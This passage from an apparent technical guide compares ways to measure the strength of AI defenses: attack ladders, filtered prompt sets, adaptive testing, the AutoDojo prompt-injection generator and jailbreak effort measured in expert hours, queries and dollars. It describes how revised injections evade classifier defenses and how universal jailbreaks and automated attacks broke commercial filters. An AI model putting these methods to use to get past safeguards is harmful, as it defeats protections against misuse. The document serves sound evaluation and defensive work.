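With only the weakest attack, all three ASRs would be below 5%. The attack with a difficulty of 2 separates the defenses clearly. The defenses can be compared by the difficulty at which the ASR in each column passes 50%. The weakest defense passes it between difficulties of 0 and 2, and the middle one between 2 and 4. The strongest never passes it, so its result is a censored observation, meaning the tester knows only that its crossing point is above 4.

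Evaluators should test every defense against every attack in the series, from weakest to strongest. In their three-stage test of PromptArmor and the Sanitizer, Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a stronger attack only where the weaker ones had failed, so their results show how much each stage added but not how well the later attacks would have worked alone.

A ladder also needs an order of difficulty that holds for all the defenses, and real attacks often don't have one. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) compares 10 models under 30 attacks, with the same software and judge throughout. GPT-OSS-120B has an average ASR of only 9.13%, and half of the attacks never succeed against it, but one reaches 82% and another 51.1%. On a ladder without those two, the model would look much stronger than it is. GPT-3.5-Turbo has an ASR of at least 50% for every attack and 100% for several, so its results can't be used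 to rank the strongest attacks.

One way to guarantee the order is to use a single attack with growing budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts, because the chance of at least one success can't fall with more attempts. But such a ladder covers only one kind of weakness, so it's better to build one for each major type of attack and report the crossing points side by side.

### Keeping the prompts that models fail

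Another way to make a test harder is to keep only the prompts that current models fail, as OpenAI did for its Production Benchmarks. Maple and colleagues used a milder version to choose the 264 harmful requests in the MLCommons benchmark. They ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 systems and kept those that at least two systems answered unsafely. For each type of harm, they then took the 75 remaining prompts that the most systems had handled safely, and two people chose the final 24. This leaves room for jailbreaks to raise the rate of unsafe responses, while excluding prompts that never produce harmful content.

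The selected prompts turned out to be easier than the screening suggested. All 24 violent crime prompts had at least two unsafe responses out of 12. At that rate, the eight systems in the benchmark would have given at least 32 unsafe responses out of 192, but they gave three. The eight systems may have been safer than the screening panel, but judge errors could explain much of the gap. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, about 12% of the prompts that all 12 systems answered safely will still get two or more flags. With around 1,000 prompts per type of harm, that is more than enough to fill the 75 places. Ranking by the number of safe responses would then favor these prompts, since most of them have only two flags.

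Selecting prompts that certain models failed also makes those models look worse than they are. Suppose an older model and an equally strong newer one each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, including 40 that both fail. If the tester keeps the 100 prompts that the older model failed, the ASR is 100% for the older model and 40% for the newer one. Running the older model again on the kept prompts removes the part of this gap that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from weaknesses specific to that model.

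*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this penalty on four language-understanding benchmarks. The study used an algorithm that discards the questions a given model answers easily, and repeated the process with 18 models. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it was the one used for filtering, and none rose.

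The rankings of the other models also changed with the choice of filtering model. On one benchmark, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, on a task where guessing gives about 33%. Filtering moved the scores from near the ceiling to near chance, where a few answers can change the whole ranking. Stronger filters also left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. A safety test built from failures will probably collect borderline requests and judging errors in the same way.

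Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several models might spread the penalty more evenly, although it wouldn't reduce the share of disputed questions. It is cleaner to select with models outside the comparison. Maple and colleagues adopted this rule for the models they used to create and tune their attacks, but later found that they had broken it once by using Qwen2.5-7B, one of the eight systems tested, to help write one of the 11 attacks. They calculate that dropping the attack would lower the model's unsafe rate by at most (1 − R)/10, where R is its rate under all the attacks. For an R of 40%, that is 6 points. The bound may understate the problem, because they also used the model to help choose the settings of the other attacks.

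Testers should publish their selection rule, whatever it is. Beyer and colleagues note that many papers use a subset of a dataset, sometimes to focus on harder examples, without properly documenting which prompts they kept or why. Other researchers then have to rerun every earlier defense on their own subset to make a fair comparison. Beyer and colleagues recommend that each new dataset include a small predefined set for development, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims.

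### Anchor items

Results on a harder set of attacks can't be compared directly with older results. If last year's defense stopped 97% of the old prompts and this year's stops 80% of the new ones, nobody can tell from those figures which defense is stronger. To make the results comparable, the tester can include some of the same prompts in both tests, called anchor items, or run some of the same defenses on both.

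With item response theory, linking the old and new scales means adding a constant. Suppose 20 anchor attacks have an average difficulty of 0.5 on the old scale and −1.2 on the new one. The new average is lower because the new scale's zero is the average of a stronger group of defenses. Adding 1.7 to every new estimate puts it on the old scale, so a new defense with a θ of 0.3 has an old-scale θ of 2.0. The anchors won't all shift by the same amount. If their shifts have a standard deviation of 0.8, the link has a standard error of 0.18 with 20 anchors and 0.4 with four.

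*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* simulates two security systems that face only one attack in common, basic phishing. The weaker system also faces port scans and denial-of-service attacks, while the stronger one faces three much harder attacks. Comparing the two therefore relies partly on other systems that faced random mixtures of attacks. If phishing were the only link, the tester couldn't check whether phishing had become easier for some unrelated reason.

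Good anchors are moderately difficult for both groups of defenses. A prompt that every new defense stops has no finite difficulty on the new scale, so a tester who keeps only the prompts that beat current defenses should reserve the anchors before discarding the rest. Anchors must also stay secret. If developers train on them, they will look easier on the new scale, and the correction will make every new defense look stronger than it is.

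### AutoDojo

Ladders and selected prompts use attacks that already exist. A benchmark can also generate stronger ones. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built one for prompt injection that revises its attacks against each defended agent. The attacker sees how often an injection worked, but not which defense is running, what the agent was thinking or why an attempt failed. The procedure has four steps:

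1. Score a few existing injections by the number of user tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
2. Have a language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, compare the best five and suggest why they worked or failed.
3. Have it write one new injection, and score that in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been six rounds, then keep the best new injection.

The main tests cover the banking, Slack and travel settings of AgentDojo, with 57 user tasks and 389 combinations of user task and injected goal. Ma and colleagues left out the office workspace because their agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's there. They tested ten defenses on five models. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, where "static" means AgentDojo's standard fixed injection:

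| Defense | How it works | Static ASR | AutoDojo ASR | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Warns the agent about instructions in data | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
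| DataFilter | Language model that removes injections | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Limits tool use to fit the user's request | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | Enforces fixed policies on data and tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values from untrusted text | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

Under the static attack, six defenses have attack success rates (ASRs) within 8.2 points of each other. AutoDojo widens that range to 28 points and reverses much of the order. PIGuard goes from joint best of the six to worst, while Progent, which had the highest static ASR, stays at 7.7%. This is probably because PIGuard looks for text that resembles an instruction, and AutoDojo found injections that resemble ordinary data. Progent restricts which tools the agent can use, however the injection is worded.

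The test of Progent was slightly easier to pass than it should have been. To save money, Ma and colleagues ran Progent and DRIFT with a cheaper auxiliary model while revising the injections, then switched to GPT-4o for the final scores. Injections revised against the GPT-4o version might have succeeded more often.

The 389 cases share only 21 injected goals, so they also amount to fewer than 389 independent trials. If outcomes for the same goal had a correlation of 0.2, the cases would give about as much information as 86 independent ones. PIGuard's 28.0% would then have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, but it would still be far from zero. The differences between Progent, DRIFT and ROPE could easily be due to chance, and Ma and colleagues say they don't treat small differences as findings.

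In five rows of the table, AutoDojo has a lower ASR than the static attack. This can happen because its procedure must return a new injection, even when an existing one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever injection worked best, so the higher of the two figures is the fairer estimate of each defense's weakness.

PIGuard's increase to 28.0% is also its largest on the five models. Its ASR rose from zero to 10.5% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5.1% on GPT-5.4-mini, 4.6% on Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.8% on Claude-Haiku-4.5. Progent's ASR was at most 7.7% on all five. On Claude-Haiku-4.5, AutoDojo's ASR was at most 1.8% with any of the defenses or none. The model resists these attacks by itself, so this part of the comparison is saturated and a buyer can't use it to choose a defense.

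Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo raised PIGuard's ASR from 6.6% to 14.8%, while Progent's fell from 15.2% to 12.7%. But with Progent the agent completed only 6.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defense, so this result is weaker evidence of robustness than Progent's AgentDojo result.

The same study suggests a way to change the difficulty without changing the attack. With no defense, the static injection succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user's request specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to look up details such as an amount, and 87.5% when the user left the choice of action to outside content. A tester whose attack success rates are near the floor could therefore add more open-ended tasks. However, the 87.5% figure comes from only four user tasks, and the pattern didn't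 appear in one of the AgentDyn settings, so testers would need to check for it in each new environment.

### Adaptive attacks and adaptive tests

AutoDojo is an adaptive attack that rewrites its injections to succeed as often as possible. An adaptive test instead leaves the text of every item unchanged and chooses which item to run next, preferably one with about an even chance of success. A tester can combine the two, using the attack to find out how badly a defense can fail and the test to compare its strength with that of other defenses.

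If every defense meets its own attack, a fair comparison has to hold the search for attacks constant. AutoDojo gives every defense the same starting injections, the same attacking model and six rounds, so the 28.0% for PIGuard reflects a standard amount of effort. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best on each defense. This method is good for breaking defenses but poorly suited to ranking them.

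The result still depends on how the tester sets up the search. Ma and colleagues varied their settings for PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rate (ASR) was 26.0% with two rounds and 30.8% with twelve. With two other attacking models, it was 26.2% and 24.9%. Giving the attacking model the reason each attempt had failed, along with the classifier's internal scores, lowered the ASR to 23.4%, apparently because the model optimized for getting past the filter and produced injections that the agent ignored. These differences would not change the conclusion about PIGuard, but they are large enough to reorder defenses whose ASRs are a few points apart.

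The unit of the budget also matters, because two attacks with the same number of prompts can use very different amounts of computation. Beyer and colleagues estimate that GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients, needs 256,000 forward passes through the model per prompt with its default settings. PAIR, in which one language model revises prompts for another, needs about 60,000. A software bug can also waste the budget on one model but not another. When Beyer and colleagues mishandled a single whitespace token, GCG's success rate on Llama-2 fell by 28%, which a tester who didn't notice the error would have attributed to the model's robustness.

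Even when every model faces the same search, that search can be too weak for the strongest defenses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies two search methods to each model, one random and one guided by experts. It counts universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have many, but neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so those two tie at zero. The threshold makes such ties more likely, because a model whose most effective jailbreak succeeds 70% of the time gets the same count as one whose most effective jailbreak succeeds 5% of the time. Reporting the highest ASR found for each model might separate Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

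### How an adaptive test works

Computerized adaptive tests are common in education. They need an item bank, which is a collection of items with known difficulty (b) and discrimination (a). For defenses, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with an estimate of θ, usually the average for defenses tested earlier.
2. Find the unused attack that would be most informative at that estimate. If all attacks have the same discrimination, this is the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.
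3. Run the attack and record whether the defense stopped it.
4. Estimate θ again from all the results so far.
5. Stop if the standard error is small enough. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Suppose the bank has attacks at every level of difficulty, all with a = 1, and the prior for θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A test might begin like this:

| Attack | Difficulty | Result | New estimate of θ |
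|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Stopped | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.04 | Stopped | 1.82 |
| 3 | 1.82 | Succeeded | 1.25 |

The standard error is still about 1.05 after three attacks and falls to 0.3 after about 44. A fixed test in which the defense stops 95% of the attacks would need about 230 attacks to reach the same standard error of 0.3.

The gain is larger for stronger defenses. With a = 1, 100 attacks that the defense stops half the time give a standard error of 0.2. With 100 attacks that it stops 99% of the time, the standard error is 1.0, and the tester would need about 2,500 such attacks to reach 0.2. These figures ignore the prior, which matters little for a test this long.

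Judge errors also distort results less when attacks are well matched. The judge that raised a true ASR of 0.5% to 2.5% would raise a true ASR of 50% to only 51%.

The main drawback is that each defense faces a different selection of attacks, so the tester can no longer compare two defenses prompt by prompt, and the ranking depends entirely on the item parameters being right. For a comparison of five defenses, a fixed set of moderately difficult attacks is often better. Similarly, Spagliardi and colleagues see item response theory as most useful when many models will take the same expensive benchmark over time, and they advise running the full benchmark for a one-off evaluation.

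### Staircases

A staircase is a simpler procedure, used in hearing tests, in which the tone gets quieter each time the patient hears it and louder each time the patient doesn't. With an attack ladder, the tester moves up one rung when the defense stops an attack and down one when an attack succeeds. The test soon stays near the rung where the defense stops about half the attacks.

Suppose a ladder has ten rungs and the test starts at rung 4. The defense stops attacks at rungs 4, 5 and 6 and fails at 7. It then stops an attack at 6, fails at 7 and 6, stops attacks at 5 and 6, and fails at 7 again. The direction changed at rungs 7, 6, 7, 5 and 7. The average of these is 6.25, leaving out the first because it depends on the starting point. This is a rough estimate from ten attacks, and a useful one would need several times as many.

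The tester can target a different success rate by changing the rule. If the test moves to stronger attacks only after the defense stops two in a row, but to weaker ones after any attack succeeds, it settles at the strength where the defense stops about 71% of attacks.

A staircase procedure requires only that the difficulty levels be in the right order and roughly evenly spaced, so a team can use one without a calibrated bank of attacks. Each level needs many different prompts, because repeating the same one would partly measure the defense's reaction to that prompt. An adaptive test is more efficient because it uses every earlier result to choose the next attack, and it gives a standard error at each step. Both procedures are slow with a human judge, who must assess each attack before the next can be chosen. Running attacks in batches of ten or twenty reduces the delay but is slightly less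 efficient.

### Results for language models

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested an adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking, on six language models at various stages of training. The six benchmarks covered general abilities such as knowledge and reasoning, not safety. The researchers calibrated the items on 102 other models, then checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. With 10 items, predicted ranks were off by an average of 20.0 places when items were chosen at random and 10.1 when the adaptive method chose them. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1 and 8.3 places.

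The method also delayed saturation. On the HellaSwag benchmark, one model's accuracy hardly improved during the last 30% of its training, but its estimated ability kept rising. In another experiment, the test stopped once the standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighboring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through, so a fixed-length test would have been too long early on or too short later.

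Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. They measured how closely the ranking from a short test matched the ranking from the full benchmark, and looked for the shortest adaptive test with a rank correlation of at least 0.90:

| Benchmark | Total items | Items in the adaptive test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
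| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 (target not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The savings are large on AIR-Bench, but random selection did at least as well on HarmBench and SafetyBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the error in predicting the full score and found a clearer advantage for adaptive selection on HarmBench. On HarmBench and two other benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to 4% to 21%. With 50, random selection was as good or better on five of their eight benchmarks.

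Both studies mainly checked whether a short test reproduces the result of a long one. If the long test is saturated, agreement with it is weak evidence that the short test is accurate. Most models are near the floor for attack success rate (ASR) on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, so a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking doesn't establish that the adaptive test can order those models correctly.

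Researchers have tried adaptive testing only on models' safety training, and only with fixed, one-shot prompts. There seem to be no published trials on filters, system prompts or layered defenses. Such a trial would need a bank of attacks calibrated on many defended systems, and comparisons of defenses rarely include enough systems.

### How adaptive tests fail

Leaked attacks can distort the score of an adaptive test more than that of a fixed one. If a developer learns 20 of the 1,000 attacks in a fixed test, the score can change by at most 2 points. In an adaptive test of 44 attacks, the same 20 could determine almost half of the result if they are among the most informative. Some are also easy to identify, because a test that always picks the most informative attack starts with the same one for every defense. Choosing at random among the ten most informative attacks makes the test harder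 to exploit.

Beyer and colleagues confirmed that a model trained on a dataset looks more robust on prompts from that dataset or a similar one. They propose using separate sets for training and testing, and releasing new test prompts regularly, perhaps every quarter. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret for a similar reason. The underlying requests still come from a public set, but the team plans to use unpublished ones in later versions.

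A poorly calibrated attack bank makes the test look more precise than it is. Suppose the algorithm uses a discrimination of 2 for its attacks, but the true value is 1. It will stop after about 11 attacks and report a standard error of 0.3, but the real one will be about 0.6 at best. Adaptive selection makes this error more likely because it tends to pick attacks with high fitted discrimination, and many of those values are too high by chance when the calibration sample is small.

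Poor calibration may partly explain the bad result on SafetyBench. Spagliardi and colleagues had only 29 models for the benchmark's 11,435 items. They calibrated the item bank on 19 of them and kept the other ten for testing. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they had equally few models for WMDP, where adaptive selection beat random selection.

Selecting items that discriminate well can also hide a defense's specific weaknesses. This selection helped in Hofmann and colleagues' tests because mislabeled questions tend to discriminate poorly. A set of 100 random questions from one benchmark contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive selection. But an attack that beats a few otherwise strong defenses also discriminates poorly, so the algorithm may skip it. An adaptive test could easily give GPT-OSS-120B a high θ without ever running the attack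 that succeeds against it 82% of the time. Testers should run at least one attack of each major type on every defense, even if the algorithm would skip some of them.

The last problem arises when the bank has no attacks hard enough for the defense. If the hardest attacks have a difficulty of 2 and the defense has a θ of 6, the defense stops 98% of them. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take more than 600 attacks of that difficulty, and most banks would run out first. The test therefore needs a maximum length as well as a target standard error, and a defense that reaches the maximum length without a failure should get a lower bound on θ instead of an estimate.

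Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty, so the bank can't distinguish between models that are stronger than every model in the calibration group. They recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models. For defenses, the equivalent items are attacks that beat every defense in the calibration group.

An algorithm can only choose among the attacks in the bank, so someone has to keep writing harder ones. Ma and colleagues have published the injections that AutoDojo found, which could serve as the hardest attacks in a ladder or as new items in a bank. But AutoDojo generated each injection against a particular defense, which would put that defense at a disadvantage, just as a model is at a disadvantage on prompts selected from its own failures. A tester comparing PIGuard with Progent should therefore use injections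 generated against other defenses.

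## Measuring the effort an attack takes

Attackers with enough time and skill may beat every defense in a comparison, and a tester who records only whether each defense was beaten will then give them all the same score. The tester can still record how much time, how many queries or how much money each attack took.

### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a red team that tries to get past AI companies' safeguards. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to one model. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found one in every system it had tested.

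The time its experts needed varied a great deal. For two systems released six months apart, the team looked for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers about biological misuse. The first system took 10 minutes, because an attack that was already public worked on it. The second took over 7 hours and required a new attack. Both attacks worked about equally well once the team had them. The head of the red team gave further comparisons in a talk, Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*:

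| Comparison | Harder to break | Easier to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older system | over 7 hours | 10 minutes | about 40 |
| Recent models from two developers | 5 hours | 30 minutes | 10 |
| Biological misuse and other harmful requests, same model | 5 hours | 10 minutes | 30 |

The model in the last row would look well defended to someone who tested only biological requests and poorly defended to someone who tested only the others, so giving a model a single attack time can be misleading.

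Models with open weights, which anyone can download, were also quick to break. According to a summary published with the talk, they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Users can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any separate filter, and the developer can't patch copies already downloaded.

AISI's 2026 results mostly concern cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version of them. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours.

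Seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 do not show that defenses stood still, because the two figures are for different kinds of misuse and the attackers had also improved. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks.

### Queries to first success

For automated attacks, a natural measure is queries to first success, the number of queries an attacker sends up to and including the first that works. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) defines a similar quantity, the number of samples needed to get an unsafe response to a given prompt. If each query succeeds independently with probability p, the average number of queries to first success is 1/p. An attacker therefore needs 100 queries on average against a defense with an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% per attempt, and 200 if the ASR is 0.5%.

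In that simple case, the measure contains the same information as the curve of success within k attempts. The measure remains meaningful when an attacker learns from each failure, because it doesn't require the attempts to be independent or equally likely to succeed.

The tester has to decide what counts as a success and when to start counting queries. Getting one forbidden answer usually takes far fewer queries than finding a universal jailbreak. A finished universal jailbreak may work on the first try, so the count should include the queries used to develop it. Judge errors also matter more than usual because a false success ends the run. A person should therefore confirm each success before the run stops.

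### Attacks that run out of time

Some attacks will still have failed when the time or money runs out. Suppose that eight experts each attack defense A, another eight attack defense B, and everyone has a limit of ten hours:

| | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to success | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 | 2, 3, 6 |
| Stopped early, after 4 hours | 1 expert | 1 expert |
| Still unsuccessful after 10 hours | 1 expert | 4 experts |

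If we average only the successful attacks, A lasted 4.2 hours and B lasted 3.7, so B looks weaker even though only half as many experts broke it. This average leaves out the attacks that B resisted longest. Counting each of those as ten hours would be better, but it would still underestimate B, and we still wouldn't know how to count the expert who stopped after four hours.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a study early or reach its end without having the medical event being studied. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) warns that discarding such patients introduces significant bias. In its example, patient A has the event after 5 years, B has it after 10, and C's record ends after 8 years without it. Discarding C would lose the information that C lasted longer than A, even though we can't tell whether C would also have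 lasted longer than B.

Survival analysis keeps these cases as censored observations. Its basic tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of attacks that have not yet succeeded by time t:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all success times up to t

where d is the number of attacks that succeed at a given time and n is the number still in progress just before it. For defense B, eight attacks are in progress at 2 hours and one succeeds, which leaves 7/8, or 87.5%. At 3 hours one of seven succeeds, and the share falls to 75%. One expert stops at 4 hours, so only five are still working at 6 hours, when one of them succeeds. The share is then 75% × 4/5 = 60%. The expert who stopped counts for the first four hours and not afterward.

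| Hours | A: in progress | A: share unbroken | B: in progress | B: share unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 87.5% | 8 | 100% |
| 2 | 7 | 75% | 8 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 62.5% | 7 | 75% |
| 5 | 4 | 47% | 5 | 75% |
| 6 | 3 | 31% | 5 | 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 16% | 4 | 60% |

A's median time is 5 hours, and B's is more than 10. The area under each curve gives the average time the defense held during the ten hours, which is 5.3 hours for A and 7.5 for B. But the log-rank test, the usual way to compare two such curves, gives a p-value of about 0.14, so even a difference this large could be due to chance.

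The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that experts stop early for reasons unrelated to their progress. If they stop because they have run out of ideas, the remaining experts are more likely to succeed, and the defense will look weaker than it is. An account ban also violates the assumption, because the ban is part of the defense. The tester could let the attacker continue with a new account and add its cost to the total. If every unsuccessful attack runs to the same limit, these problems don't arise, and the estimate is the share of attacks that have not yet succeeded.

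*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied survival analysis to five models acting as agents. An automated attacker had up to ten plans for each of 176 harmful prompts and stopped at the first that worked. Prompts that survived all ten plans were treated as censored observations. To compare models with similar final success rates, the paper added up the share of prompts broken after one plan, after two plans, and so on up to ten. The sum is 6.0 if the first plan breaks 60% of the prompts and later plans break no more, but 0.6 if the same 60% break only on the tenth plan.

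This sum can hide important differences, though, so it is better to publish the curve as well. A model scores 3.0 if the attack succeeds on 30% of prompts with the first plan and on no more after that. It also scores 3.0 if the attack succeeds on none until the sixth plan and then on 60%.

Talokar and colleagues also estimated hazard ratios, which measure how much a factor multiplies the chance that the next plan succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed. For the model Qwen3-Next, attacks in Telugu had a hazard ratio between 0.44 and 0.74 compared with English. The researchers gave each harmful goal its own baseline so that differences in difficulty between goals wouldn't distort the result. A tester could estimate the effect of a defense in the same way. The Telugu result doesn't necessarily mean the model was more robust in that language, since the main cause seems to have been the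 model's poor use of its tools.

### The price of a first universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what an attacker would spend to find one attack that meets its 75% standard for a universal jailbreak. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has the leaderboard's toolkit for combining known techniques. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on about a hundred requests. These were the estimated costs in July 2026:

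| Area of misuse | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure is over $14,200 in all five areas. Measuring cost in dollars therefore separates Grok from Gemini but leaves the two strongest models tied, just as a success rate would. An attack could still cost less than $14,200. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share of working ones could be as high as 0.3%, in which case the average search would take about 330 combinations. A lucky attacker could find one much sooner, and one with a better search method could find one for much less.

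The biological results may partly reflect judge errors. In a check against human labels, the automated judge missed 33% of the true successes in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on all 72 biological requests would average 48 recorded successes, below the 54 needed, and would qualify about 8% of the time. The error rate is uncertain, because it comes from 60 responses, and ten biological jailbreaks did qualify on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the limit of $14,200 is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the judge missed 11% of the true successes.

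The costs also depend on the search method. They would be roughly 5 to 11 times as high without the initial test on eight requests. When an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations instead of picking them at random, the share that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. Grok's success rate thus fell from 3.5 times Gemini's to 1.7 times.

A simpler calculation divides total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok's cost for cyber is $24 by this method, which makes cyber its weakest area. In the table, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four areas in which the search succeeded against Grok. The table's estimates give less weight to jailbreaks that share most of their components, so many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks were probably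 variants of one another. Both methods put the four models in the same order, but their figures can't be mixed in one comparison.

### Hours and computing reported for classifiers

Developers often cite the amount of testing a defense has been through. The best-known figure is for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for harmful content. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that they withstood more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming with only one fully successful attack. If every hour had the same chance of success, that result would be compatible with an average of about 660 to 146,000 hours per success. The 3,700-hour total also isn't comparable with the 7 hours of AISI's own test, because it includes the time of every participant who failed.

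OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a standard AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This figure measures OpenAI's effort, but without the number of jailbreaks found, it doesn't show how hard the model is to break. AISI's experts still found some jailbreaks before the model's release.

In 2026, AISI broke the Constitutional Classifiers with a fully automated attack, and Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty program. AISI also used the method on the filter that screens inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5:

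| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5 input filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the attack | about $330 | about $210 |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Average score on harmful questions | 25.5% | 75.6% |

Anthropic's defense looks stronger when effort is measured in dollars, and OpenAI's looks stronger when it is measured in queries. Neither ranking is sound, because the two attacks reached very different levels of success. Additional prompting raised the score against Anthropic's defense to 68%, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

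The unit of effort should depend on what limits the attacker. A cost of $330 would stop almost nobody, but 660,000 queries give a provider many chances to notice the attack. AISI ran the attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, and says that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. A real attacker might have needed many accounts, and the $330 doesn't include the cost of those accounts.

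It doesn't include development either, which took months. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the method, even with AISI's help. Breaking the first defense with a new automated attack therefore takes months of work, but attacking the next one may cost only a few hundred dollars. A report should give the development time and the cost of running the attack separately.

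### Why attack times are hard to compare

AISI gives one time for each system, and a single time depends heavily on luck. Suppose two defenses are equally strong and an attacker is equally likely to succeed in any given minute. If each were attacked once, the two times would still differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time, and by a factor of 10 or more about 18% of the time. The 40-fold gap between the older and newer systems is therefore fairly convincing, especially as there is a known reason for it, but the tenfold gap between developers is less convincing.

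For a planned comparison, the number of successful attacks needed across both defenses is roughly

4 × 7.85 / (ln r)²

where r is the ratio between the rates at which the two defenses fall, and 7.85 is again the factor for a 5% test with 80% power. A threefold difference takes about 26 successful attacks and a twofold difference about 65. Few teams can afford that many with experts who need most of a day for each, so human time is better suited to finding large differences.

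Experts also differ in skill and learn as they go. An expert who breaks A may then use the same idea on B, making B look weaker than if the expert had attacked it first. If each expert attacks both defenses, half starting with A and half with B, the analyst can compare each expert's two times and average out much of the effect of learning. This works poorly if experts learn more from attacking one defense than the other.

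Once an attack is published, breaking a system can take much less time. The 10 minutes for AISI's older system exclude the time spent inventing the public attack, and before its publication, breaking the system might have taken hours. A tester can therefore report two times, one with every known attack allowed and one for finding a new attack after the developer has blocked the known ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing and searched for new ones with its latest automated attackers.

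Automation also increases how much an expert can do in an hour. In 2026, an expert can have AI agents generate and test attacks, so a defense that took 7 hours to break in 2025 might now take one hour even if it is no weaker. To compare defenses from different years, the tester should attack the older defense again with current tools.

### Whether cost counts as security

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defenses with adaptive attacks, asking only whether a well-resourced attacker could succeed. By this standard, a defense that takes a day of computing to break isn't secure. The strongest reason for this standard is that an attacker may have to do this computing only once, since others can reuse a universal jailbreak with almost no effort.

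AISI accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse but argues that delay is valuable. Strong defenses on the most capable systems can create what it calls an adaptation buffer, a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but malicious users can't yet access it easily. During that time, governments can strengthen rules and society can prepare.

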